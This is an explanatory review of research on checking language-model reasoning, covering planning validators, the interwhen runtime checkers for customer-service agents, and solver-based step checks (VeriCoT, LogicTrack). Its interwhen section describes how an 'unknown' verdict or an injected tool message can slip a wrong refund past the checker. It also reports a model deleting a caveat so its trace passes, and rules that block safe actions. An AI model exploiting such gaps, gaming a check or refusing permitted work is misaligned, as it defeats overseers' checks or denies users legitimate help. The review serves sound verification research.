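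GPT-4 was worse at explaining why a plan was invalid than at judging whether it was valid. Of 40 Blocks World plans in which it had included an impossible action, it recognised 25 as invalid but never correctly named the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy as a critic in the Game of 24 from 87% to 99%, and the whole loop then solved 32% of problems instead of 3%, but this took 17 times as many output tokens. In Blocks World the same change left the loop at 53%, because GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong plans but rejected more right ones.

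### Is checking easier than solving?

Hopes for self-critique often rest on the computer science argument that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. For example, one graph in the study has 14 points, 17 links and three colours. There are 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 ways to colour it, but checking a colouring takes only 17 comparisons. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the argument to language models, on the grounds that a solver has to find a whole chain of valid deductions, whereas a checker only has to test the steps of a chain it already has.

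This holds for an algorithm that makes the 17 comparisons, but Stechly and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 makes them. They argue that if a model mostly retrieves text resembling its training data, the number of comparisons a task needs does little to predict how well the model will do. In one of their logs, GPT-4 flagged points 11 and 13 as both being colour 3, although 13 was colour 1. It missed that points 0 and 9, which are linked, were both colour 1.

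Even a model that works through every comparison can reject many correct answers, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. If each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct colouring with 17 links passes with probability 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42.

The claim about retrieval fits newer models less well. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. When random strings replaced all the names, GPT-4.1 solved none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, averages 97% on the easier kind of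 problem that Stechly and colleagues used.

These results measure only how well models produce plans, and a model that does this well may still be poor at checking them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work on tasks where models are better at generating answers than at verifying them. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL because a model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the tasks.

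### What retries contribute

The last column of the first GPT-4 table gives the results without criticism. GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or 15 attempts had failed. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocks World, this worked about as well as telling the model its first error. In Blocks World, it accounted for 28 of the 47 percentage points gained.

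Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the benefit comes from generating many guesses and filtering them with a sound checker. Their Blocks World result is an exception. The loop solved 60% of the 100 problems when VAL reported only that the plan was wrong, and 87% when it reported the first error. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, so feedback on where a plan failed seems to have helped GPT-4 repair it.

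Extra attempts are of little use without a way to pick out the right one. Taking the most common of 15 answers scored 42% in Blocks World, barely above the 40% for a single answer. A filter has its own limit, which is that the model must sometimes produce a right answer. If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently, then k attempts would solve a problem with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

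With p = 0.4 and k = 15, this is over 99.9%. The actual figure was 68%, and 25 attempts raised it only to 72%. GPT-4 evidently had almost no chance of solving some problems, and on those a validator can only reject every attempt.

### Programs written and programs run

Reasoning written in formal notation remains unchecked until something runs it. In *Operability as Structural Grounding* (*Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*), Gasparro and Ciancarini separated the effects of formal notation and execution. Their first task was a maze in which the solver has to collect keys before passing through locked doors. Models either reasoned in prose, wrote a search program and worked out its result in text, or wrote a program that a Python interpreter ran.

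The second task was to schedule jobs on shared machines by a tight deadline. The formal notation was answer set programming, in which the user writes logical rules and a solver, here Clingo, finds a solution that satisfies them.

| Model and task | Trials per condition | Prose | Program traced in text | Program run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mazes | 45 | 71% | 56% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mazes | 45 | 75% | 60% | 100% |
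| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scheduling | 30 | 23% | 13% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harder mazes | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, harder mazes | 10 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote a correct search program and then reported a path the program would not have returned. Its scores were lower with unexecuted programs than with prose, but neither difference was statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that notation alone brought no benefit than that it did harm.

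The increases from 56% to 100% and from 13% to 97% measure more than the effect of checking. The interpreter computed the path and Clingo computed the schedule, so the model no longer had to do either. In the scheduling comparison, the model also had up to three attempts with feedback when Clingo ran the rules, but only one attempt otherwise. The success rate with Clingo on the first attempt was 47%.

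Gasparro and Ciancarini credit the rise from 47% to 97% to error messages that let the model make directed repairs, and argue that blind retries would only have repeated the process. They did not test blind retries, though, and the GPT-4 results suggest that these can help a good deal. If each attempt had an independent 47% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 85% of the time. The real figure might be lower, since the model could make the same mistake each time. Its typical mistake was to leave out part of the rule that two jobs can't use one machine at once. Clingo solves whatever rules it receives, so catching such an omission requires comparing the schedule with the original problem.

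The newer models, which write long reasoning traces, had different results. Gemini 3 Flash solved every maze in all three conditions, though its paths averaged 30% longer than the shortest route when it reasoned in prose and 4% longer when it traced a program in text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero in the traced condition because it used up its 32,000 output tokens in all ten trials before giving a path. Ten trials are too few to tell how common this is.

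### Where self-critique helps

The strongest evidence for self-critique in planning comes from Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used models from October 2024. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-critique raised accuracy on Blocks World problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote among five critiques of each plan raised it to 89.3%. The same loop with the validator VAL as the critic reached 91.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocks World.

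Much of the improvement came from the critique prompt, which contained the full PDDL rules and instructions to go through the plan one action at a time, listing the preconditions, testing them and writing out the new state. In effect, the model carried out the validator's procedure in text. In a separate test on problems with up to seven blocks, this prompt raised accuracy from 56.1% on the first attempts to 79.5%. Accuracy was 74.4% without the rules and 64.0% without either the rules or the detailed instructions. When the prompt no longer asked for a check of each action, accuracy was 57.5%, hardly better than on the first attempts.

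This also explains some of the disagreement with the GPT-4 study. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro critique prompts from that study and problems in ordinary English, self-critique added less than one point, or about nine with step-by-step reasoning. It added 26 points when the problems were in PDDL and the model reasoned step by step.

Most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that the model accepted. On the main test set with up to seven blocks, the loop reached 79.5% with self-critique and 92.7% with VAL. The model also sometimes reached the right verdict despite errors in its record of the state. In one trace that Bohnet and colleagues reproduce, it correctly accepted a plan after recording block b3 as both clear and not clear.

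In tests on later models, self-correction also worked better on tasks with explicit conditions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their own answers. The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, which require choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. The study did not compare revision with a fresh second attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

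Even when a model can observe what it is checking, it makes more mistakes on harder cases. In *As Expected?* (2026), Qwen3.6-Flash predicted the result of each of its actions, except those actions that only sought information, and then judged whether the observed result matched. It was right in 87% of 232 easy cases and 65% of 68 harder cases, which required interpreting changes to objects or their relations.

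### What each kind of check costs

For 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, Bohnet and colleagues' loop made about 6,300 model calls, or 14,000 with five votes per critique. Asking the model for a single answer to each problem took 1,000 calls. A validator replaces all the critique calls with runs of an ordinary program. In Blocks World, the validator needs no extra specification because the best critique prompt already contains the rules that VAL reads.

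When nobody has written formal rules for a task, self-critique is easier to set up than a validator because the model can start from a description in ordinary language. Bohnet and colleagues point out that a perfect checker is unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest, and give holiday trips and meetings described in ordinary language as examples of tasks that suit conventional planners poorly. To build a validator, someone must decide what counts as a valid trip and express it in code, but that code can then check every later plan. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) argues for this effort where rare errors matter, because a sound validator keeps invalid plans from being carried out, however often the model proposes them.

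Models can now write some of this code, but not yet reliably. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing executable checkers for agents' work. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the correct verdicts. The checkers' main fault was rejecting valid solutions. Depending on the model that wrote them, they accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and between 4% and 21% of invalid ones. A generated checker therefore needs to be tested before it can replace a sound validator.

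## Reasoning traces checked while they are written

A validator that reads finished plans can send the model back to try again, but it can't undo an action an agent took before giving its final answer, such as refunding the wrong card. The interwhen system, which Bhat and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and three universities, therefore runs its checkers while the model is still writing. Its developers call this LLM-Process-Modulo, after the LLM-Modulo design for finished plans. The results below come from a revised version of the 2026 paper and are for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model from July 2025, unless another model is named.

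### The checking loop

Before a run, the system needs a set of checkers and a mapping that lists which of them apply to which kind of state. The run then follows these steps:

1. The model writes its trace as usual, and a monitoring program watches for step boundaries. In puzzles, a boundary comes after every 40 paragraph breaks. In agents' work, each tool call and each tool response is a boundary.
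2. At a boundary, the program extracts the values that the checkers need. It reads a tool call's name and arguments directly. For other values in a puzzle, it forks the model, which means that it copies the text so far, adds a short prompt and has the same model complete the copy. The main trace never contains this prompt.
3. The program runs the relevant checkers while the main model keeps writing.
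4. If a checker finds a violation, the program stops the model, deletes everything written since the boundary, adds the checker's feedback and lets the model continue from there.
5. The program allows five corrections. A further violation ends the run with "No solution".

Suppose the model is playing the Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5. The prompt added to the copy begins a sentence about the expression found so far, and the model completes it in about 20 tokens. If it writes 5 × 5 − 1, a short Python program finds that the value is 24 but one 5 is missing. The system then inserts a first-person remark into the main trace. The remark starts with "Wait", describes the error and rules out using the same expression again. If the model later finds 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5), the system inserts a remark saying that this expression is correct and will be the final answer, which ends the search early.

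Bhat and colleagues first prompted the model to write its whole trace in a format that a program could parse, but later replaced this method with forking. With forking, the model can reason in any style, but the checkers read only what the copy writes. In a maze, the copy lists each move with its position, direction and a running count of turns. This list is new text, so a checker that detects a move through a wall can't determine whether the main trace contained that move.

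Checks run alongside the model, so they barely delay it when they find nothing wrong. However, the system holds "write" tool calls (those that change something, such as cancelling an order) until the check finishes, because deleting text would not reverse them.

### A refund rule with three verdicts

In one of the paper's examples, a shop's rule says that refunds for cancelled orders must go back to the payment source. A language model generates the function `check_refund_mode(order_id, payment_source, refund_target)` from the written rule. The mapping attaches this function to the tool call `cancel_order(order_id, refund_target)`, so the check runs whenever the agent tries to cancel an order.

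The call supplies the order number and the refund target, but a language model has to find the payment source earlier in the trace, for example in the result of an order look-up. The function then tests whether the refund target equals the payment source. The table shows this test for an order that the customer paid for with card A.

| Payment source found in the trace | Refund target in the call | Verdict | Result |
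|---|---|---|---|
| Card A | Card A | True | The call goes ahead |
| Card A | Card B | False | The system blocks the call and gives feedback |
| None | Card B | Unknown | The call goes ahead unchecked |

In a talk about the system, Bhat's colleague Amit Sharma describes the false verdict in a similar case. An agent uses the wrong payment ID for a return, the checker responds "Refund to credit card not allowed", and the agent corrects the call.

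The unknown verdict is the weak point because it counts as compliance. The published algorithm receives only a pass-or-fail value and a feedback message from each checker, so it can't distinguish "unknown" from "true". An agent that never looks up the order could therefore refund the wrong card without triggering the check. Another rule requiring the look-up before any cancellation could prevent this, or the system could block write calls whenever a verdict is unknown.

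The function is also stricter than the full policy. Bhat and colleagues say elsewhere that the policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card, so a test for equality would reject a legitimate refund to a gift card.

### Generating checkers from a policy

Claude Opus 4.7 generates the checkers once, before the agent starts work. It receives the policy, a description of the task and a list of the agent's tools, then writes a function for each rule and the mapping from states to functions. For a telecom company's customer-service policy, this took about 35,000 tokens and cost about $2.

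The generated code can still misstate a rule. Reading all of it takes expertise, so another version of interwhen has the language model write three things in Lean: a formal specification of the rule, a function that checks the rule, and a proof that the function matches the specification. In the refund example, the specification states that a refund method is valid if it is the original payment method or a gift card. The function returns true for these two categories and false for a third, "different payment". The proof covers all three cases and shows that the function returns true exactly when the specification holds. If Lean rejects the proof, the language model tries again.

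The proof would catch a function that left out gift cards only if the specification included them, so a person has to compare each specification with the policy. Here, the fuller wording of the policy requires an *existing* gift card, but the specification has only one category for all gift cards. The function also receives a category instead of a card number, so something else has to decide whether a particular card is the original one, and the theorem doesn't cover that decision.

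For the telecom policy, a person compared all 20 rules with their specifications and found no mismatches, which took much less reading than checking the full code would have. On the telecom tasks described below, the score was 83.77% with the Lean checkers and 87.70% with Python checkers that people had validated. The difference is four or five of the 114 tasks, and the paper gives no error bars to show whether it could be due to chance.

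### When corrections help in the long run

Bhat and colleagues model the system as a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. After each step, the trace is either compliant or non-compliant, and six probabilities describe what happens next. The values in this table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Probability that ... | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | a compliant trace breaks a rule at the next step | 0.05 |
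| γ | a non-compliant trace recovers without help | 0.02 |
| β | the checker detects a violation | 0.90 |
| β′ | the checker passes a compliant trace | 0.98 |
| φ_fix | feedback repairs a real violation | 0.60 |
| φ_safe | a compliant trace stays compliant after a false alarm | 0.90 |

Without checking, the long-run share of time that the trace is compliant is

γ / (γ + δ) = 0.02 / 0.07 ≈ 0.29.

With checking, a compliant trace stays compliant with probability a₁, and a non-compliant one becomes compliant with probability b₁:

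a₁ = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe = 0.931 + 0.018 = 0.949

b₁ = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ = 0.540 + 0.002 = 0.542

The long-run share is then

b₁ / (b₁ + 1 − a₁) = 0.542 / 0.593 ≈ 0.91.

The improvement comes from faster recovery. Checking raises the chance of recovery at each step from 0.02 to 0.542, while the chance of staying compliant hardly changes.

The paper's first theorem states that, when γ is above zero, checking does at least as well in the long run exactly when

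γ / δ ≤ b₁ / (1 − a₁).

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is about 10.6. False alarms lower a₁, which reduces the right side, but in this example they could not reverse the gain. Even if every compliant step set off a false alarm and every false alarm led to a violation, a₁ would be 0 and the long-run share would be 0.542 / 1.542 ≈ 0.35, still above 0.29.

False alarms can do more harm to a model that already follows the rules well, so a checker that helps a weak model may make a stronger one worse. Suppose δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, so the trace is compliant 95% of the time without checking. If the checker raises a false alarm on 20% of compliant steps (β′ = 0.8) and feedback leaves the trace compliant only 60% of the time (φ_safe = 0.6), then a₁ = 0.912 and b₁ = 0.56, and long-run compliance falls to about 86%.

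The second theorem guarantees that, for tasks of any fixed length, checking does not reduce compliance if three conditions hold. First, without checking, a compliant trace must be at least as likely to stay compliant as a non-compliant one is to recover. Second, feedback on a real violation must work at least as well as leaving the model alone. Third, there must be no false alarms, or a false alarm must be no more likely to cause a violation than an ordinary step is. The first example fails the third condition because a compliant trace stays compliant with probability φ_safe = 0.90 after a false alarm, but 1 − δ = 0.95 on an ordinary step. Starting from a compliant trace, the probability of compliance is slightly lower with checking than without it after one step (0.949 against 0.95), but higher after two (0.93 against 0.90).

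Bhat and colleagues estimated some of these probabilities for two telecom rules for which the logs were enough to determine compliance. Without checking, δ was 0.45 and γ was 0, so the language model never recovered from a violation. The checker made no mistakes, and its feedback always worked (β = β′ = φ_fix = 1). With checking, measured compliance rose from 0.62 to 1.00. The chain predicts long-run compliance of 0 without checking and about 0.69 with it, so it correctly predicts an increase but not the measured values. Bhat and colleagues point out that long-run values need not match results from short tasks. Another likely reason for the mismatch is that the chain counts every violation as a non-compliant step, even if feedback repairs it immediately, whereas the real system deletes the faulty text or blocks the call. Since there were no false alarms, these measurements don't test the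 case in which checking could do harm.

### Where the telecom gains came from

The telecom tasks come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, such as adding mobile data to a customer's line. To score on a task, the agent must make the right changes and leave the company's records in the right final state. In "solo" mode, the agent receives the customer's information at the start and controls all the tools.

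| Checkers in use (solo mode) | Score | Output tokens relative to no checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.17% | 100% |
| Completeness only | 38.67% | 112% |
| Written policy | 42.11% | 117% |
| Written policy and rules found in traces | 71.10% | 97% |
| All three | 87.70% | 97% |

Checkers generated from the written policy raised the score by about ten points. The largest gain, 29 points, came from rules that the policy had left out or misstated. To find these rules, Bhat and colleagues ran the model on ten training tasks and read the traces. They then corrected the policy and generated the checkers again. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2GB.

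The ten training tasks were separate from the test tasks, so the checkers did not contain the test answers. But they had information that the unchecked model lacked, and their feedback passed some of it on. The 29 points therefore combine the effects of better rules and of enforcing them. Giving the model the corrected policy without the checkers would show how much each contributed.

The last 16.6 points came from a completeness checker. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, reads the customer's request and lists the tool calls it requires. An ordinary program then checks that the agent has made them before the conversation ends. Because the list is the model's interpretation of the request, the program cannot detect a required action that the model left out. Replacing Qwen with the much larger GPT-5.4 changed the results on these tasks by at most 0.4 points.

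On its own, the completeness checker added only 6.5 points, perhaps because an agent can make all the required calls and still fail by breaking another rule.

The gains were smaller in "dual" mode, where the agent has to work with a simulated customer who also has tools. The full set of checkers raised the score there from 24.56% to 55.26%. The same checkers also raised other models' scores in solo mode, from 20.2% to 65.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 47.4% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

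On VitaBench, a set of travel-booking tasks, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 55.0% to 57.7%, which could be due to chance. The checks there were also less independent, because a language model judged whether each booking met the customer's requirements.

### Checking the steps or only the answer

To measure the value of checking during reasoning, Bhat and colleagues also ran interwhen's checkers on final answers alone, restarting the model when an answer failed. Both methods allowed up to four runs per problem. Each of the last two columns gives accuracy, followed by output tokens relative to a single unchecked run.

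| Task | Unchecked accuracy | Answer checked | Steps and answer checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.5% | 88.8% (100%) | 97.9% (133%) |
| SpatialMap | 74.7% | 74.8% (100%) | 85.3% (154%) |
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% (106%) | 99.5% (69%) |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 79.2% | 97.4% (145%) | 99.5% (117%) |
| Verina, writing code | 56.1% | 64.0% (216%) | 76.5% (226%) |

The nine-point gap in Maze reflects the limits of the answer checker as much as the benefit of checking early. Checking only the answer used almost exactly as many tokens as not checking at all, so the checker must have triggered hardly any restarts. The questions are multiple choice, and many require counting the turns in a path. A checker can find the exact wrong step in a list of moves, but the chosen option doesn't show the path behind it.

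In the Game of 24, the answer contains everything needed to check it, and both methods reached the same accuracy. Checking during reasoning still used about a third fewer tokens, largely because the system could stop generation as soon as the model found a correct expression.

Some of the gain in Maze may come from help beyond the verdict. When the forked copy lists a legal path to the exit, the system inserts a message that confirms the path and gives the number of right, left and total turns. This message contains the answer to the turn-counting questions. The simulator in the 8-puzzle study likewise gave models a corrected board along with its verdict.

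Bhat and colleagues measured how feedback affected the model's choices by replaying saved Maze traces with and without each feedback message and comparing the probability that the model would choose the right option. Across 460 messages, feedback raised this probability by an average of 33 percentage points. The first message in a trace had the largest effect, raising the probability from 0.40 to 0.88. In SpatialMap, which asks where places lie relative to one another, the average increase was only eight points.

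The specification also limits what the checks can catch. In SpatialMap, a solver tests whether the model's claims are consistent with the relations given in the question. A claim can be consistent with those relations without following from them, so an unsupported guess can pass. In Verina, the model writes functions in Lean and the checker tests only whether they compile, so a function that does the wrong thing can also pass.

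The model's own ability also limits how much checking can help, as it did with GPT-4's plans. ZebraLogic puzzles give clues about a row of houses and ask which features belong to which house. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, solved 23.4% of the largest puzzles without checking. With up to four checked runs, it used three times as many tokens and still solved only 50.5%.

### What the guarantee depends on

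Bhat and colleagues promised "100% soundness" in their original abstract. In a later abstract they limited this to soundness "with respect to full verifier", and their current paper also makes an exception for mistakes in extracting values. The guarantee is therefore that an answer has passed the available checks on the values the system extracted.

Extraction errors were rare in the paper's tests: of about 12,000 states extracted from Maze traces, five were wrong (0.04%) and 15 were missing. The chance of an error grows with the length of the trace. With 20 extracted states, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.8% if errors are independent. A wrong value can hide a violation or cause a false alarm, while a missing value lets the run continue unchecked.

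There were no errors in 14,587 tool calls, which the program reads directly, or in 398 values that the small model extracted from customers' messages. Because 398 values is a small sample, the model's true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

Gaps in the policy had a much larger effect on the telecom score. Reading traces from ten tasks revealed missing rules, and adding them raised the score by 29 points, but ten tasks are unlikely to reveal every missing rule. If nobody notices that a rule is missing, no checker tests it, and the gap isn't visible in the final answer.

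Vague rules can cause the opposite problem by blocking legitimate actions. AgentSafetyBench tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions. It describes general failures, such as calling a tool before obtaining the necessary information, rather than giving a detailed policy. Bhat and colleagues had a language model turn these descriptions into rules about which tools to block and which calls must come first. They tried one version with general rules for each environment and another that added rules for each request. Language models scored the results.

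| Rules | Safety | Helpfulness on tasks that can be done safely | Helpfulness on tasks that can't be done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.75% | 98.24% | 72.32% |
| General | 58.34% | 95.38% | 64.74% |
| With rules for each request | 72.31% | 89.26% | 59.20% |

The decline in the last column is desirable because an agent should not complete those tasks. The nine-point decline in the middle column comes from blocking safe actions. For example, the prompt for the general rules required the language model to block any tool whose description contained a warning such as "use with caution" or "beta", although such a tool may be safe for a particular request. The Markov analysis doesn't capture this drawback because it measures only compliance, and an agent that refuses every request never breaks a rule against unsafe actions.

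The guarantee also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the system. Bhat and colleagues advise in the code's documentation against using interwhen for high-risk decisions, including financial ones. They also say they have made no systematic effort to protect it from indirect prompt injection, in which outside text, such as a web page or email, contains instructions aimed at the model. In the refund example, a message hidden in a tool's output might claim that the customer had paid with card B. If the language model extracted card B as the payment source, the checker would correctly match it to the refund target and approve a refund to the wrong card. Reading the payment source directly from the shop's order records would prevent this attack.

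## Logical arguments tested step by step with a solver

A program can check puzzle moves and tool calls directly against their rules, but a step in an ordinary argument, such as "Charlie lives with his father, so he qualifies", has no such rules. To check it, a system translates the sentences into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true, the conclusion follows from the premises, a method called proof by refutation.

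### A three-sentence example

Take this argument:

1. Anyone who lives with a parent qualifies for the benefit.
2. Charlie lives with Bob, who is his father.
3. So Charlie qualifies.

In symbols, with c for Charlie and b for Bob:

P₁: ∀x ∀y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x) → Qualifies(x))

P₂: LivesWith(c, b) ∧ Father(b, c)

Q: Qualifies(c)

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", → means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not". Readers also assume, without being told, that a father is a parent:

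P₃: ∀x ∀y (Father(y, x) → Parent(y, x))

The solver receives P₁, P₂, P₃ and ¬Q. P₂ and P₃ imply that Bob is Charlie's parent. P₁ then implies that Charlie qualifies, which contradicts ¬Q. The four formulas can't all be true, so Q follows from P₁, P₂ and P₃.

Without P₃, the verdict changes because nothing connects "Father" to "Parent". The solver can make Father(b, c) true while making Parent(b, c) and Qualifies(c) false. This satisfies P₁, P₂ and ¬Q, so Q doesn't follow. The premises don't contradict Q either, because P₁, P₂ and Q can all be true together.

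Running the solver once with ¬Q and once with Q separates four cases.

| Can the premises and ¬Q all be true? | Can the premises and Q all be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Q follows |
| Yes | No | The premises contradict Q |
| Yes | Yes | The premises leave Q open |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

Contradictory premises make every conclusion pass the refutation test, so a checker also has to test the premises for consistency. A solver can also run out of time on difficult formulas and return no result.

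### VeriCoT

VeriCoT, which Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, introduced that November, applies this test to each step of a finished reasoning trace. It was built at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the formulas, and a solver called Z3 tests them. For each step, the system does the following:

1. The language model translates the step into a formula, adding new terms to the vocabulary if necessary. If repeated attempts fail, the verdict is "untranslatable".
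2. Z3 tests whether the formulas accepted so far contradict the new one. If they do, the verdict is "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the new formula follows from the accepted ones. If it does, the step passes.
4. If the accepted formulas leave the step open, the language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The system discards any that contradict the accepted formulas and runs the test again with the rest. If the step still doesn't follow, the verdict is "ungrounded".

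The trace is valid only if every step passes.

In the paper's main example, a trace goes from the claim that Charlie was born in 2005 to the claim that he is at most 18 in 2023. The accepted formulas contain nothing about ages, so the language model generates the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. With this premise, the step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18.

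Feng and colleagues write that claiming Charlie is at most 15 would produce a contradiction. It wouldn't with only this premise, because an age of 12 satisfies both limits. The correct verdict would be "ungrounded". A contradiction would require another premise that sets a minimum age.

The paper gives a real example of each failure. A biomedical trace produced a contradiction because it included the claim that certain channels in cell membranes admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, then the conclusion that they admit drug molecules heavier than that. A tax-law trace contained the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which was untranslatable because the system's logic can't express possibility. After feedback about the problem, the model made the trace checkable by deleting this caveat, and the trace passed.

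The ungrounded example comes from a puzzle about animals. The trace included the claim that the mouse eats the tiger and no other animal eats another. This was false as well as unsupported, because in the puzzle the rabbit also eats the dog. VeriCoT compares each step only with formulas it has already accepted, and those didn't include the fact about the rabbit.

### How well VeriCoT predicts correct answers

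Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (puzzles made of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (questions about tax law). The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

| Test set | Traces that passed | Correct answers when the trace passed | Correct answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
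| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass is good evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter but adds little on BioASQ and SARA. Only about 86 BioASQ traces and 56 SARA traces passed, so chance could explain the accuracy gap on either set. Most traces that failed still had correct answers, so failure is weak evidence of a wrong answer.

When Feng and colleagues turned off the stage that proposes premises, the share of traces that passed fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. A proposed premise can be identical to the step it supports, as in the first step of the Charlie example. Every statement follows from itself, so the solver's verdict on such a step is uninformative. The premise still has to be checked against the source, which the solver can't do.

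Feedback from VeriCoT increased the number of valid traces much more than the number of correct answers. After the model revised its failed traces, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On SARA, the pass rate rose from 15.2% to 25.2% and accuracy from 80.0% to 81.4%.

### LogicTrack

A finished trace may contain several steps built on one early error. LogicTrack, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, introduced in September 2026, therefore tests each step before the model continues. The model has to write every step in three parts:

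- The context lists the given premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses.
- The explanation states any background knowledge, such as "a father is a parent".
- The conclusion is the new claim.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, translates these parts into formulas. Z3 then tests whether the context and explanation together imply the conclusion. The result contributes to a reward for the step:

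reward = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the context comes from the given premises, the background knowledge is acceptable and the formulas are consistent with each other, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the premises contradict it or the translation remains malformed. If the solver leaves the step undecided, verification is α, a fixed value between 0 and 1.

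Hu and colleagues give undecided steps this partial credit because a correct step may be too hard for the solver. But under their definitions, the same credit seems to go to a conclusion that the premises neither prove nor disprove, such as "Charlie qualifies" without the premise about fathers, where the step is undecided because of a gap in its logic rather than because the solver ran out of time.

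A step needs a reward of at least 0.8 to pass, and the average over the trace must be at least 0.5. If the two parts of the reward have equal weight, an undecided step with full fidelity scores 0.5 + 0.5α, so it passes when α is at least 0.6. When a step fails, the system deletes it and gives the model feedback before another try, as interwhen does. If the permitted retries also fail, the system keeps the candidate with the highest reward and continues. A finished trace can therefore contain steps that failed the check, and later steps can depend on them.

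The check also still relies on a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which both translates the steps and judges fidelity, so one misreading can affect both tasks. Its instructions are to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts with the given premises, so an invented premise that conflicts with none of them can pass.

### Verified steps and correct answers

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. On average, LogicTrack reduced the share of unverified steps for every model and raised accuracy, though for some models only slightly. Individual results varied much more. Each cell below gives the figure without LogicTrack, then with it.

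| Model and test set | Unverified steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 37.45% → 23.82% | 54.27% → 79.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 75.63% → 27.79% | 79.31% → 77.59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 46.26% → 16.05% | 61.93% → 54.55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, e-SNLI | 38.45% → 11.18% | 22.48% → 21.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, LogiQA | 63.07% → 68.56% | 62.50% → 65.91% |

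FOLIO consists of logic problems written by people. The percentages imply a test set of 116 problems, so Gemini answered only two fewer correctly, while its share of unverified steps fell by almost two thirds. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell more on LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, where it answered about 13 fewer of the 176 correctly. On e-SNLI, which asks how two sentences relate logically, nearly nine in ten of Llama's steps passed, yet it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly.

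The two measures can differ for several reasons. A step that restates a premise passes without helping to reach the answer. The model also chooses its final answer after the checked steps, and the reward doesn't test that choice. Conversely, a model can reach a correct answer through reasoning that the translator can't express.

It is also unclear what caused the accuracy gains. In a separate test on SARA, Hu and colleagues used only the fidelity part of the reward, which depends mostly on the model judge. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still rose by 10.7 points, compared with 12.9 for the full reward, although its share of unverified steps rose from 32.55% to 37.19%. For Llama, fidelity alone gave a slightly larger accuracy gain than the full reward. These comparisons don't include retries without feedback, which accounted for much of GPT-4's improvement in the planning experiments.

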